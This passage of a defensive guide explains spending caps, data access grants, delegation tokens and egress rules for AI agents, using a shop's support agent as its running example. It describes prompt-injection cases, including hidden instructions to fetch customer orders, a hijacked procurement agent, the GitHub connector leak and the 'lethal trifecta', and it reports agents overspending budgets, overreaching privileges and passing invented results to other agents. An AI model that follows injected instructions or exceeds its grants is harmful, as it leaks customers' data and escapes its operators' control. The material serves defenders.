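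The time until someone notices matters more here than the burst, which accounts for only €1,000 of the €16,000. If the same fault began in the evening and nobody noticed for eight hours, the token bucket would allow 4,820 refunds, or €241,000, provided enough emails arrived. The cap of 100 a day would limit the loss to €5,000, or €10,000 if the fault ran past midnight. A pace limit mainly gives people time to react, so an agent that runs unattended also needs a cap on its total number of actions.

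The bound is a worst case, since it assumes that every action is wrong and does as much harm as it can. It also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action. This is reasonable for refunds but less so for emails, because a few thousand unwanted messages might lead mail providers to block all the shop's email, including correct replies.

The bound is useless when a single action can be catastrophic. If the support agent could delete the order database, *h* would be the value of the whole database, and a budget of one action would permit the entire loss. The same is true of one email with the customer list attached. The calculation works for refunds because the €50 ceiling makes *h* small. For an action without such a ceiling, the shop has to remove the tool, require a person's approval, or redesign the tool so that each call does less, for example by returning one order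 at a time.

### Reserving budget before an action

An agent can exceed a daily limit when it handles two requests in parallel, a problem programmers call a race. If the limit is €500 and the agent has already refunded €450, two processes handling separate complaints can each read the running total, find €50 left and issue a €50 refund. Both checks were correct when the software made them, but the day's total is now €550.

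To stop two simultaneous requests from spending the same money, the refund service has to check the balance and deduct the amount in one indivisible step before it sends the payment. Nothing is then left for the second request. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with agents that spent from one budget in parallel. Without a lock on the counter, spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and with a lock it never did. At a larger scale, companies sometimes tolerate a little overspending to keep their systems fast. Azure's gateways each keep a separate count, and Microsoft acknowledges that simultaneous requests can push usage slightly over the limit.

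A refund's amount is known in advance, but the number of tokens a model call uses depends on how much the model writes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) checks the total between calls, so it can block the next call but can't stop one that is already too long. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

The alternative is to reserve the most a call could cost and return the difference afterwards, but this can tie up a lot of money. Khan's default estimate reserved about six times the actual cost on average, with a median of about two and a half times. Estimates based on an exact token count were much closer but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Some reasoning models also bill for hidden tokens that a limit on answer length does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning first.

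A lost reply can also cause overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget of two payments, split equally between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the controlling software marks A as failed and returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share as well, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

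Zhu and Wang's design keeps an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof of whether it happened, so a payment that never took place can tie up part of the budget indefinitely. They tested the design with formal models and simulated crashes but not in a working business. The shop can get much of the benefit by giving each refund a reference number. After a lost reply, the refund service can check that number with the payment provider, and if it has to resend the request, it can reuse the number so that the provider recognises the duplicate.

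### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

If the support agent starts a sub-agent for each of the 400 emails and every sub-agent gets its own copy of the €500 limit, the shop has authorised up to €200,000 in refunds. A parent agent therefore has to divide its budget instead of copying it, so that its own spending plus the budgets it hands out do not exceed what it was given.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every parent follows this rule, all the agents together stay within the first parent's budget, however many layers there are. The proof goes layer by layer. A sub-agent that starts its own sub-agents can only divide its own share, so no layer can add to the total. Software can check the division before any agent starts work.

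The proof assumes that each agent's spending stays within its share. Ye and Tan found that the budgets added up correctly in all 50 runs of a team of three research agents, but in the same experiment one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000.

Equal shares can also be too small to use. Dividing €500 among 400 sub-agents gives each €1.25, which is too little to refund a kettle. A shared budget works better, with each sub-agent reserving an amount only when it needs to issue a refund. However, every sub-agent must then be able to reach the same counter. Zhu and Wang show that if agents must keep working while cut off from one another, each needs an exclusive share in advance, because otherwise two of them could spend the same money.

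Restarting an agent should not give it a new budget. Redpanda attaches each budget to the agent's name, so if someone deletes an agent and recreates it under the same name, the earlier spending still counts. A developer could presumably still get a new budget by registering the agent under a different name, so whoever approves new registry entries should check for duplicates.

### What happens at the limit

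When the support agent reaches €500, the refund service can stop further refunds, put them in a queue or ask a person.

Stopping is the safest response to a fault, but it can leave work half done. If the agent writes to the customer before it requests the refund, it may promise a refund that the refund service then blocks. The agent should confirm a refund only after the payment has succeeded. It also needs to recognize when it has reached a budget limit, or it may treat the refusal as a temporary fault and keep trying. Redpanda returns the same type of error as an ordinary rate limit, so existing software can handle it, and includes a message with the amount spent, the cap and the time of the next reset.

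Queueing works well for a legitimate peak in refunds, since customers still get their money later. It is dangerous after an error because the wrong refunds may go out as soon as the budget resets at midnight, so someone should review the queue before then.

Asking a person allows for judgement, but 390 separate requests would invite the careless approval that IMDA warns about. It would be better to show the head of customer service one summary with the number of waiting refunds, their total value and the agent's most common reason for them. If 380 are marked "lost parcel" on the day of a courier strike, she can quickly spot the mistake.

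The shop also has to decide what happens if the counter fails. Redpanda lets requests through when it can't read the budget or the current spending. That may be reasonable for model costs, where a brief outage would otherwise stop every agent, but a service that pays out money should refuse payments until it can read the total again.

### Limits and billing alerts

A limit in the request path can block requests before they incur charges, while a billing alert only notifies someone after the charges are recorded. Azure offers both, and Microsoft warns that its financial budgets are not instant caps, because they respond to billing data after the usage has occurred. If an agent is stuck in a loop that costs $40 an hour and the charges take six hours to appear, the bill will have reached $240 before the alert can go out, and it will keep growing until someone intervenes.

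Alerts are still useful. Billing data includes actual prices and discounts, so it can show that an agent has become more expensive even though its token count is unchanged. An alert can also shorten *T* in the bound on loss if the person who receives it can stop the agent. Redpanda builds a warning into the limit itself, by default at 80% of the budget, while requests still go through.

Ye and Tan repeat a second-hand account of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The agents had no budget limit or live cost monitoring. If the account is accurate, a limit of $100 a day would have kept the bill to about $1,100, even if nobody had noticed the loop.

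### Runaway loops and deliberate exhaustion

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes related records, such as requests for a missing budget feature. The largest group, with 27 entries, concerns agents that kept retrying something. The worst single loss was about $2,150. Khan looked for projects where such failures had occurred, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs in unrelated software but not how common it is.

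The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies includes a hypothetical case in which excess activity does harm beyond cost. Several agents divide the work of planning, finding information and carrying out tasks. A small flaw makes them repeatedly revise their plans and pass unclear jobs to one another, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the system. Some parts then fail, agents fill the gaps with invented results, and other agents accept these as true. With the system weakened, one agent picks a malicious tool, causing sensitive data to leak.

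Unlike a cap on refunds, a cap on tool calls or running time per task could stop this chain of events early, while it is only wasting resources. The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, partly to disrupt malicious activity.

An attacker can also cause this kind of waste on purpose. The agencies mention "sponge" attacks, which use up computing power, memory or calls to other services. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes the wider problem as "unbounded consumption". *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calls such attacks on tool-using agents "denial of wallet", a term researchers had already applied to cloud computing in 2021.

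These attacks can be hard to notice because the agent may still finish its job. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool service that drew agents into long series of calls before giving them the correct result. In tests on six models, it raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. A limit on the whole task would prevent this, but a limit on the length of each reply would not, because the attack spreads the cost over many replies.

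However, attackers can deliberately use up a cap to interrupt the agent's work. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes attackers who raise an agent's token use through the content it reads, and lists interrupted tasks and used-up budgets among the possible results. Ten people making false claims of €50 each could use up the shop's daily refund budget early in the day, leaving honest customers to wait. The cap would limit that day's theft to €500, but the attackers could cause the same interruption every day.

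The shop can make this harder by giving each customer a smaller limit within the total and checking the order before it reserves money. An attacker with many accounts can still get around a limit per customer. The shop could also keep part of the budget for long-standing customers, but refunds for new ones would then be slower. The trade-off is usually still worth it for refunds, because a late payment is easier to put right than a stolen one. It may not be worth it for an agent that handles urgent requests, such as reports of a gas leak, where an interruption could be the more serious harm.

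### What caps cost in useful work

An agent that is told its budget may still exceed it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 765 tasks with invented prices for each tool. Even when the prompt included the prices and the amount spent so far, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. Both models are small and no longer new. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that most of the open models it tested used more tool calls than their instructions allowed.

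Liu, Tian and colleagues' agents completed more tasks when software enforced the budget. With the simplest method, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 30.9% to 44.9%. But the test counted any overspending as a failure, even if the answer was right, so the increase doesn't show that a cap helps agents find answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, varied how many times a research agent could call each of its two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading pages. On a set of difficult questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6% correctly with 100 calls per tool, 10.5% with 30 and 10.3% with 10. When the software showed the agent its remaining budget after each step, it answered 12.8% correctly with 10 calls per tool. So a tenfold cut in the budget lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and showing the agent its remaining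 budget seems to have made up the loss. The model is more than a year old, and newer ones may use a large budget better.

The size of the cap can determine whether an agent finishes its task. *The Default Trap* (2026) reports how many responses agents needed to complete airline customer-service tasks. In one set of runs with a Gemini model, 7.7% had succeeded after ten responses and 30.8% after twenty, with no further gain by the limit of sixty. A cap of twenty would have prevented none of the successes, while a cap of ten would have prevented three-quarters of them. The sample may be as small as 39 runs, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/39. Agents that first received a plan gained a few percentage points after twenty responses, so the right cap can depend on how developers set up the agent.

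Caps can also save a lot of money for a small loss in results. Ye and Tan gave pairs of agents 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and the other checking it. The pairs solved 37 problems when limited to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and 42 with six rounds and no token limit. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. The limits cut average token use by 90%, largely by preventing a few extremely long runs. The limited agents could also see their remaining budget, which may explain part of the saving.

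More recent models still struggle to manage fixed budgets on large jobs. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to process millions of items, such as product listings, within ten hours and five million tokens. The budget was too small for a model to read every item, so the agent had to build a program that could process them within those limits. In 48 of 60 runs, the result was clearly worse than the same model achieved on a sample of items when it read them one at a time. On one task, however, Claude Opus 5 kept about 82% of its quality at roughly one 657th of the cost. Runs ended abruptly when the budget ran out, and unsaved answers did not count. An organisation that sets a hard limit should therefore have its agents save partial results as they go.

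None of these tests involved a shop's busiest day, when a cap that is normally harmless may stop useful work. If the manufacturer recalls the €32 kettle and 60 customers ask for refunds totalling €1,920, the budget covers 15 of them. The other 45 customers wait even though the agent has made no mistake. Permanently raising the daily limit to €2,000 would avoid the delay but quadruple the most that the agent could lose on any other day. A temporary increase is better, with an end date that the refund service enforces so that nobody has to remember to lower the limit.

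The shop can use past refunds to set the ordinary limit a little above the busiest normal day. That keeps interruptions rare but still allows harm that builds up slowly. A fraudster who gets the agent to pay one false €45 claim every day will take €16,425 in a year, slightly more than the 320 mistaken refunds would have cost in half an hour, without ever coming near the €500 limit. A monthly or yearly cap would help only if it were so tight that it also stopped honest refunds. The shop is more likely to find the fraud by having someone check a random sample of refunds each week, including those from days well under the limit.

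## What does it mean to grant an agent access to data?

A cap on the number of lookups would do little to protect the shop's customer list, because the support agent could fetch every order in one lookup. The data grant determines what a lookup can return.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a grant as part of a user's authority that passes to an agent under stated conditions, within the organisation's policy. It uses "approval" more narrowly, for when a person confirms one sensitive step or widens the grant. It also distinguishes a grant from a tool. The support agent's order lookup tool lets it request any order, but the grant determines which orders it receives.

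### The parts of a grant

A complete grant covers seven things. The table compares a careless grant for the support agent with a better one.

| Part | Careless grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Any program with the shared "AI tools" key | support-agent-01, with its own key |
| Source | The shop's database | Order records |
| Rows and fields | Everything | Orders of the customer who wrote; items, price, address and delivery status |
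| Operation | Read and write | Read |
| Purpose | Customer service | Answer that customer's open complaint |
| Person represented | Nobody | The customer who wrote |
| Expiry | None | Access to each order ends when the complaint closes; the whole grant ends on 31 December |

The hidden instruction to fetch the last 500 orders would work under the careless grant but not under the better one. Careless grants are common because they are quick to set up and never block the agent's work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

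The limit on rows works only if the model does not choose the customer number, because an attacker's email could cause it to enter another customer's. The program around the model should therefore take the sender's address from the mail system, match it to a customer and add that customer's number to every query. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) automates a similar check with software that sits between an agent and its tools. For sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, the software rejects a value that appears only in untrusted content the agent has read. The same value can pass if the user's own request contains it.

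An agent's purpose in looking up data is much harder to check than the source it uses. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) recommends basing permissions on resources, because a company can list its databases and folders but would struggle to list every operation involved in a task like "draft a financial report".

### Acting as itself or for someone else

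An agent can act under its own identity or on a person's behalf. The support agent might count late parcels every night for a report, using its own rights because nobody asked for that particular count. If a new support worker asks the same agent to find an order, it acts for her.

If the agent used its own rights for her request, she could read anything the agent can read, including records that the shop has never opened to her. If it used all of her rights, the agent could open files that have nothing to do with its job. The shop avoids both problems by allowing only what both sets of rights permit. Let *U* be what the user may read and *C* the agent's ceiling, meaning the most it may read for anyone:

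*U* = {order records, returns policy, staff rota}

*C* = {order records, returns policy, support inbox}

*U* ∩ *C* = {order records, returns policy}

The worker can't use the agent to read the support inbox, and the agent can't use her login to read the staff rota. The same rule applies to rows and fields. A customer has a right to see her own orders, and the agent's ceiling might cover everyone's orders but not card details. When the agent acts for her, it can read only her orders, without the card details.

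Vault, a product that stores an organisation's passwords and keys and controls access to them, applies this rule to registered agents. According to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, Vault first checks whether the user's policies allow a request, then whether the agent's "ceiling policies" also allow it. The ceiling can only reduce access. If an agent has no ceiling policies, Vault refuses every request it makes on someone's behalf, so forgetting to set a ceiling causes a visible failure instead of an unnoticed leak. Vault also adds a narrow default ceiling unless an administrator turns it off. The default ceiling prevents an agent working for an administrator from using her rights to loosen its own limits.

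The ceiling does not apply when the agent acts as itself. Vault then uses the policies attached to the agent's own identity, which could be much broader. An agent with a strict ceiling might therefore get around it by sending the same request under its own identity. To prevent this, the shop should give the support agent few rights of its own and have the surrounding program, not the model, choose the identity for each request.

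The intersection also grows with the user's seniority, so the agent can reach more data when it works for the finance director than for a new support worker. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, notes that an attacker can wait for a task from a highly privileged user. A low ceiling on the agent's permissions therefore matters most when the user has broad access.

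### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the confused deputy with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, neither of which the attacker could have done directly. Staff are slow to notice because the logs look like a trusted agent's usual work.

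The finance system in this story checks only that each request comes from the procurement agent, and each one does. It has no information about who prompted the request. In a second scenario from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. If the agent had acted with only the rights that it and the employee shared, the device would have blocked the deletion, because the employee had no right to delete the logs.

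The intersection would not always have protected the procurement department. If the attacker's instructions had reached the agent while it was working for a manager who can approve payments, both sets of rights would have allowed the payment. The organisation would then have needed a tighter restriction on the agent, such as a maximum payment amount or a second person's approval.

### Checking at start-up and at each call

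In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and uses internal tools to look up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on access decisions stored at start-up, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

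Checking an agent's permissions at each call, rather than only at start-up, can detect when one has ended. It can also take account of facts that aren't known at start-up, such as which customer has written and whether her complaint is still open.

Checking permissions at each call adds little delay. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of about 0.08 milliseconds to verify one permission, a tiny fraction of the time a model takes to write a tool call. It is harder to write rules precise enough to be worth checking. If the grant covers the whole database, a check at each call will approve all of an attacker's lookups.

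### Passing a grant to another agent

Suppose the support agent asks a sub-agent to compare a customer's photo of a broken kettle with the item on her order. The sub-agent needs to read that order, so the support agent has to pass on part of its own access.

South and colleagues propose a way to record such handoffs, starting with the one from a person to an agent. It extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets someone give a calendar service access to her flight bookings without giving it her airline password. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when its authority ends. It can also include an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. A service that receives a request can then confirm which person authorised which agent.

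Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao set out exact conditions for later handoffs. The new token must cover the same action and the same resource as the old one. If the old token allows *b* calls, expires at time *e* and permits *d* further handoffs, the new one must satisfy

*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

The support agent might hold a token to read order 1047 up to five times in the next ten minutes, with one handoff allowed. It could give the sub-agent a token to read order 1047 twice in the next three minutes, with no further handoffs. It could not give the sub-agent a token for order 1048, or one that lasts an hour. Since no handoff can add authority, the last agent in a chain never has more than the first. Each handoff also lowers *d*, which limits the length of the chain.

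Each agent signs the token it passes on, so the tokens form a record of who granted what to whom. Before allowing a call, the software traces this record back to the original token and refuses the call if any token along the way has been altered or revoked. Revoking the support agent's token therefore also disables its sub-agents' tokens. In small controlled tests, the software rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

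A valid chain can still carry too much authority if some restrictions are lost along the way. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the software issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The credential is valid, so the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob. The shop would make the same mistake if it granted access to one customer's orders but issued a key to the whole order table.

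The support agent can also bypass the chain by pasting the order into a message to the sub-agent. The sub-agent then has data it never had permission to read, and the database can't block the transfer. Controlling this requires rules on where data may go after an agent has read it.

### What revocation leaves behind

When the support agent's grant expires on 31 December, the order database rejects its lookups, but the data the agent read during the year remains wherever the agent or the surrounding software stored it.

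*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states that information passes through: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. It argues that data governance has traditionally dealt only with collection. For example, when an agent retrieves a customer's address from a shop's order database to answer a complaint, the address becomes part of the text that the model reads. The agent may save a note that the customer has moved to Lyon. The address may also appear in a weekly summary of complaints, in a search index that helps the agent find similar cases, in the shop's logs and possibly in the model provider's logs. Revoking the agent's access to the order database does not delete any of these copies.

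Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that changing permissions can't retrieve information someone has already received. If the connection fails during a request, revoking the credential prevents a second attempt, but someone still has to find out whether the first one succeeded.

The shop can limit what data remains after a grant ends if it plans for this when it approves the grant. The agent's notes can refer to order 1047 instead of repeating the address, so anyone who needs the address later must have a current grant. The search index can check the reader's rights at each search and drop entries whose source no longer exists. The logs can record which fields the agent read but not their contents. The shop will probably want to keep logs after the grant ends, but few people need to read them. Inferences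 are the hardest to remove. A note that a customer "complains a lot" contains no field from the order database, and a search for her address won't find it.

Short expiry times also make revocation less important. A service can verify a signed token without contacting its issuer, but it won't learn that the token has been revoked unless it also checks a current revocation list. An out-of-date list can do little harm if tokens last 30 seconds, as in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's sample policy for bank transfers, but tokens that last a year need a reliable, current list.

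### Experiments with limited privileges

Models are poor at limiting their own privileges under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) let four models manage their own use of tools and tried 500 carefully constructed attacks on each in two set-ups. On average, 90.6% of the attacks succeeded when the agents worked step by step and 79.1% when they wrote a plan first.

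In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) separated the requests a model makes from their effects. He gave five small models ordinary tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with malicious instructions in the content they read. He recorded each model's next request and submitted it unchanged under different credentials. Of the 2,054 requests that fell outside the models' tasks, 1,649 took effect under a broad credential and none took effect under credentials limited to the task. Under the broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions had a harmful result, depending on the model.

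Hagverdiyev wrote the permitted actions for each task himself and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside them. Any working check would therefore have stopped every harmful request, which makes the zero less impressive. The experiment does show that the credential made the difference, not a better decision by the model. It did not measure whether the agents finished their tasks correctly.

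The limits are harder to set when each task isn't known in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. Separate software checks every call against the list. When the model proposes a revision, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether the new list permits any call the old one did not. If the new list permits no additional calls, the revision takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it.

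Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data, and on a similar set called ASB. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules by hand and tested it on AgentDojo and another set, InjecAgent.

| Limits and model | Test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with limits | User's tasks completed under attack, without → with limits |
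|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

The limits prevented most attacks in every test, but it is less certain how much they reduce the useful work an agent completes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent's published software on AgentDojo, where the agent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack and 68.0% with no attack, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap with no attack. They say that Progent's automatically written rules often blocked legitimate calls containing details the rules didn't cover. They were comparing a rival system with their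 own and ran each test only once, so the exact gap may be unreliable. Still, the result casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' finding that the limits barely reduce useful work.

AgentCap's designers wrote its rules after reading the descriptions of the test's tools and tasks, though they did not change the rules once the tests began. This gave AgentCap an advantage that a shop would not have, since it can't read its customers' requests in advance. AgentDojo and InjecAgent also date from 2024, so nobody designed their attacks to get around AgentCap's limits.

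The Progent result on AgentDojo is weaker evidence about data grants than it appears in the table. Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely, so the test mostly measured limits on what the agent could do with information, such as send it or pay someone.

Other tests had worse results. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed check before each action cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the check allowed. Another version of the design refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps an agent's applications apart, wrongly flagged 18.3% of harmless two-tool tasks as attacks. SEAgent, a newer system, flagged none of them.

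None of these checks can stop an attack that aims to change what the agent writes to its own user. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o were of this kind. The others succeeded because of gaps in the rules, such as a sensitive detail that nobody had marked for checking. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for the same weakness, because its guarantees are only as good as its list of permitted calls.

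Training can make a model more restrained, but the effect so far is modest. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained agents to avoid using authority that a task didn't need. On 400 tasks, this reduced the rate of overreach by about seven percentage points. They recommend using the training alongside permission checks, not instead of them.

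### Tasks whose data needs emerge later

A customer writes that the shop has swapped her parcel with her sister's. To fix this, the agent needs to see the sister's order, which its access grant excludes. Nobody could have predicted this need from the agent's job description, and an attacker could tell the same story to get a stranger's address.

Noyan tried to predict permissions from the wording of each task, using requests from six departments of an invented company. Limiting each agent to what its department might need removed 27.9% of the excess access that came from giving it all 15 permissions, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding a model that predicted each task's needs raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions the model should have left in place. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and a commercial model, Claude Haiku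 4.5, did so in 11%. Neither met the threshold for practical use that Noyan had set in advance, which was under 10%. The experiment involved no actual attacks.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. The agent first gets enough access to work out what the task requires, then looks for a way to complete it within the existing grant, and asks for more only if it finds none. With the swapped parcels, the shop could let the agent check whether the second order exists and whether the courier has delivered it, without showing it the name or address. The agent could then ask the sister to write from her own email address, which would bring her order within the normal grant. This takes longer than opening both orders at once, but no customer sees another's details. If the sister doesn't reply, the agent can ask a member of staff for access to that one order for ten minutes.

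The choice of method matters as much as the exact permissions. An agent that looks for swapped parcels by sending every order to an outside service may need access to every order, but only because it chose that method. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare several adequate plans before anyone decides what access the task requires.

### Purposes that software cannot verify

The better grant lets the agent read an order only to answer a complaint. The request the database receives identifies the order but not how the agent intends to use it, so a lookup to answer a complaint is identical to a lookup to find out where someone lives.

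AgentCap requires the model to declare a purpose from an approved list with each request. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say this declaration is not evidence of good behaviour, because the model supplies it. A model that has followed a hidden instruction can still declare "answer a complaint". The declaration does stop a program from reusing a permission granted for one declared purpose under a different one, and it lets auditors compare the declared purpose with what the agent did next.

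The shop can check part of the purpose limit against facts outside the model. The database could refuse a lookup unless the customer who placed the order has an open complaint about it. This would stop the agent from browsing old orders but not from misusing the order it is supposed to read. People have to enforce the rest of the limit afterwards by comparing a sample of lookups with the replies that followed.

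Rules in plain language don't solve this problem, partly because terms such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a manager's instructions into exact permissions, which the manager reviews before they take effect. The manager still has to catch any errors in the translation.

### Users who approve everything

Staged access and Progent both rely on a person to judge requests for more access, so careless approval, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", can undermine both.

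In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically, as a careless user might, and only 1.0% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. This is encouraging, but the result depended on the policy-writing model not requesting dangerous permissions, rather than on the solver's guarantee, since every expansion the solver flagged was approved. The policy-writing model also reads the results of the agent's tool calls, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile text in those results may lead it to relax the rules. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion and removed anything inappropriate, though a tired support worker may be less careful.

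Asking for approval less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's revisions on AgentDojo needed approval, because the rest added no access. Zhou and Zhang also suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. They suggest that each request show the person what extra access she would be giving and whether a less intrusive way exists. "Allow access to order 1048 for ten minutes?" is easier to judge than "Allow database access?"

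The shop should also prevent approvals from exceeding the agent's ceiling or the approver's own rights. A support worker who approves every request then can't give the agent the payroll records, but she could still give it the whole customer list, one order at a time, if both she and the agent may read any order. A volume budget can limit that loss. If the agent may open the orders of at most 100 customers a day, a day of careless approvals exposes no more than 100 customers.

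## How do egress rules restrict where outputs may go?

Once the support agent has read an order, the data grant no longer controls what happens to the details. The agent could put the customer's address in a reply, a message to a sub-agent, a support ticket or a web request. Egress rules determine which of these the shop's software lets through.

### Network, recipient and content

The broadest rule applies to network connections. A firewall checks each connection's destination against an allowlist. The program that runs the support agent needs to reach the order database, the mail system, the payment provider and the company that hosts the model. The model's host is easy to overlook, but the program sends it every order the agent reads as part of the model's input.

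A network rule can't control what happens inside a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the network allows email, a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email. Similarly, GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, keeps public and private projects on the same site, so a firewall can't distinguish posts to private projects from posts to public ones.

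A second rule therefore has to check the recipient, which may be an email address, a chat channel, a ticket or a public page. A channel's readers may change from day to day. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes a sample rule for Teams that fetches a channel's current members before the agent posts to it.

A third rule checks the content. The shop might block card numbers, attachments and any order number that doesn't belong to the recipient. Links need checking too, because a link can carry information to whoever runs the site it points to. Microsoft suggests treating links to sites outside the allowlist as public channels.

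Suppose the agent has refunded the €32 kettle and written a reply to the customer, Marie.

1. The surrounding program connects to the shop's mail system. The mail system is on the network allowlist, so the firewall permits the connection.
2. The mail system compares every address on the email, including any copies, with the address on Marie's order. There is only one recipient, and it matches.
3. A content check finds Marie's order number, no attachment, no card number and no link outside the shop's own website. The mail system sends the reply.

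If hidden instructions made the agent upload the customer list to an unknown website, the firewall would block the connection. If they made it copy the reply to an outside address, the recipient check would stop the email. An attacker who is also a customer could pass both checks by having the agent write to the address on his own order. The content check might still catch an attached customer list, but the shop is much safer if the data grant keeps the agent from reading the list at all.

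Under all three rules, the mail system refuses by default, so if a check fails to run or no rule covers a message, it holds the message for a member of staff. The rules sometimes inconvenience honest customers. If Marie orders from her home email address and complains from her work one, the agent can't reply to her work address. The shop could have it reply to her home address instead, which is safer than letting the model decide whether both addresses are hers.

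### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of these stops the attack. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't give the agent instructions. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing, and without outside communication, the agent can't deliver what it finds. The support agent's ordinary job involves all three, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies.

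Willison lists attacks of this kind that researchers had reported against widely used products. Three were only weeks old when he wrote, including one on Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak, and another 14 went back as far as April 2023. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data could leave by. The models could presumably still follow hostile instructions, but they could no longer send the data out by that route. This is good evidence that egress rules are practical, although it doesn't show that each vendor found every route.

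One of the three recent cases involved GitHub's official connector for AI agents. A stranger could post a request in a public project that caused a programmer's agent to publish material from a private project the programmer could read. The agent used valid credentials throughout. Microsoft describes a fix in which software marks text from public projects as untrusted and text from private projects as private. An agent that has read both can't post publicly. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, isn't interrupted.

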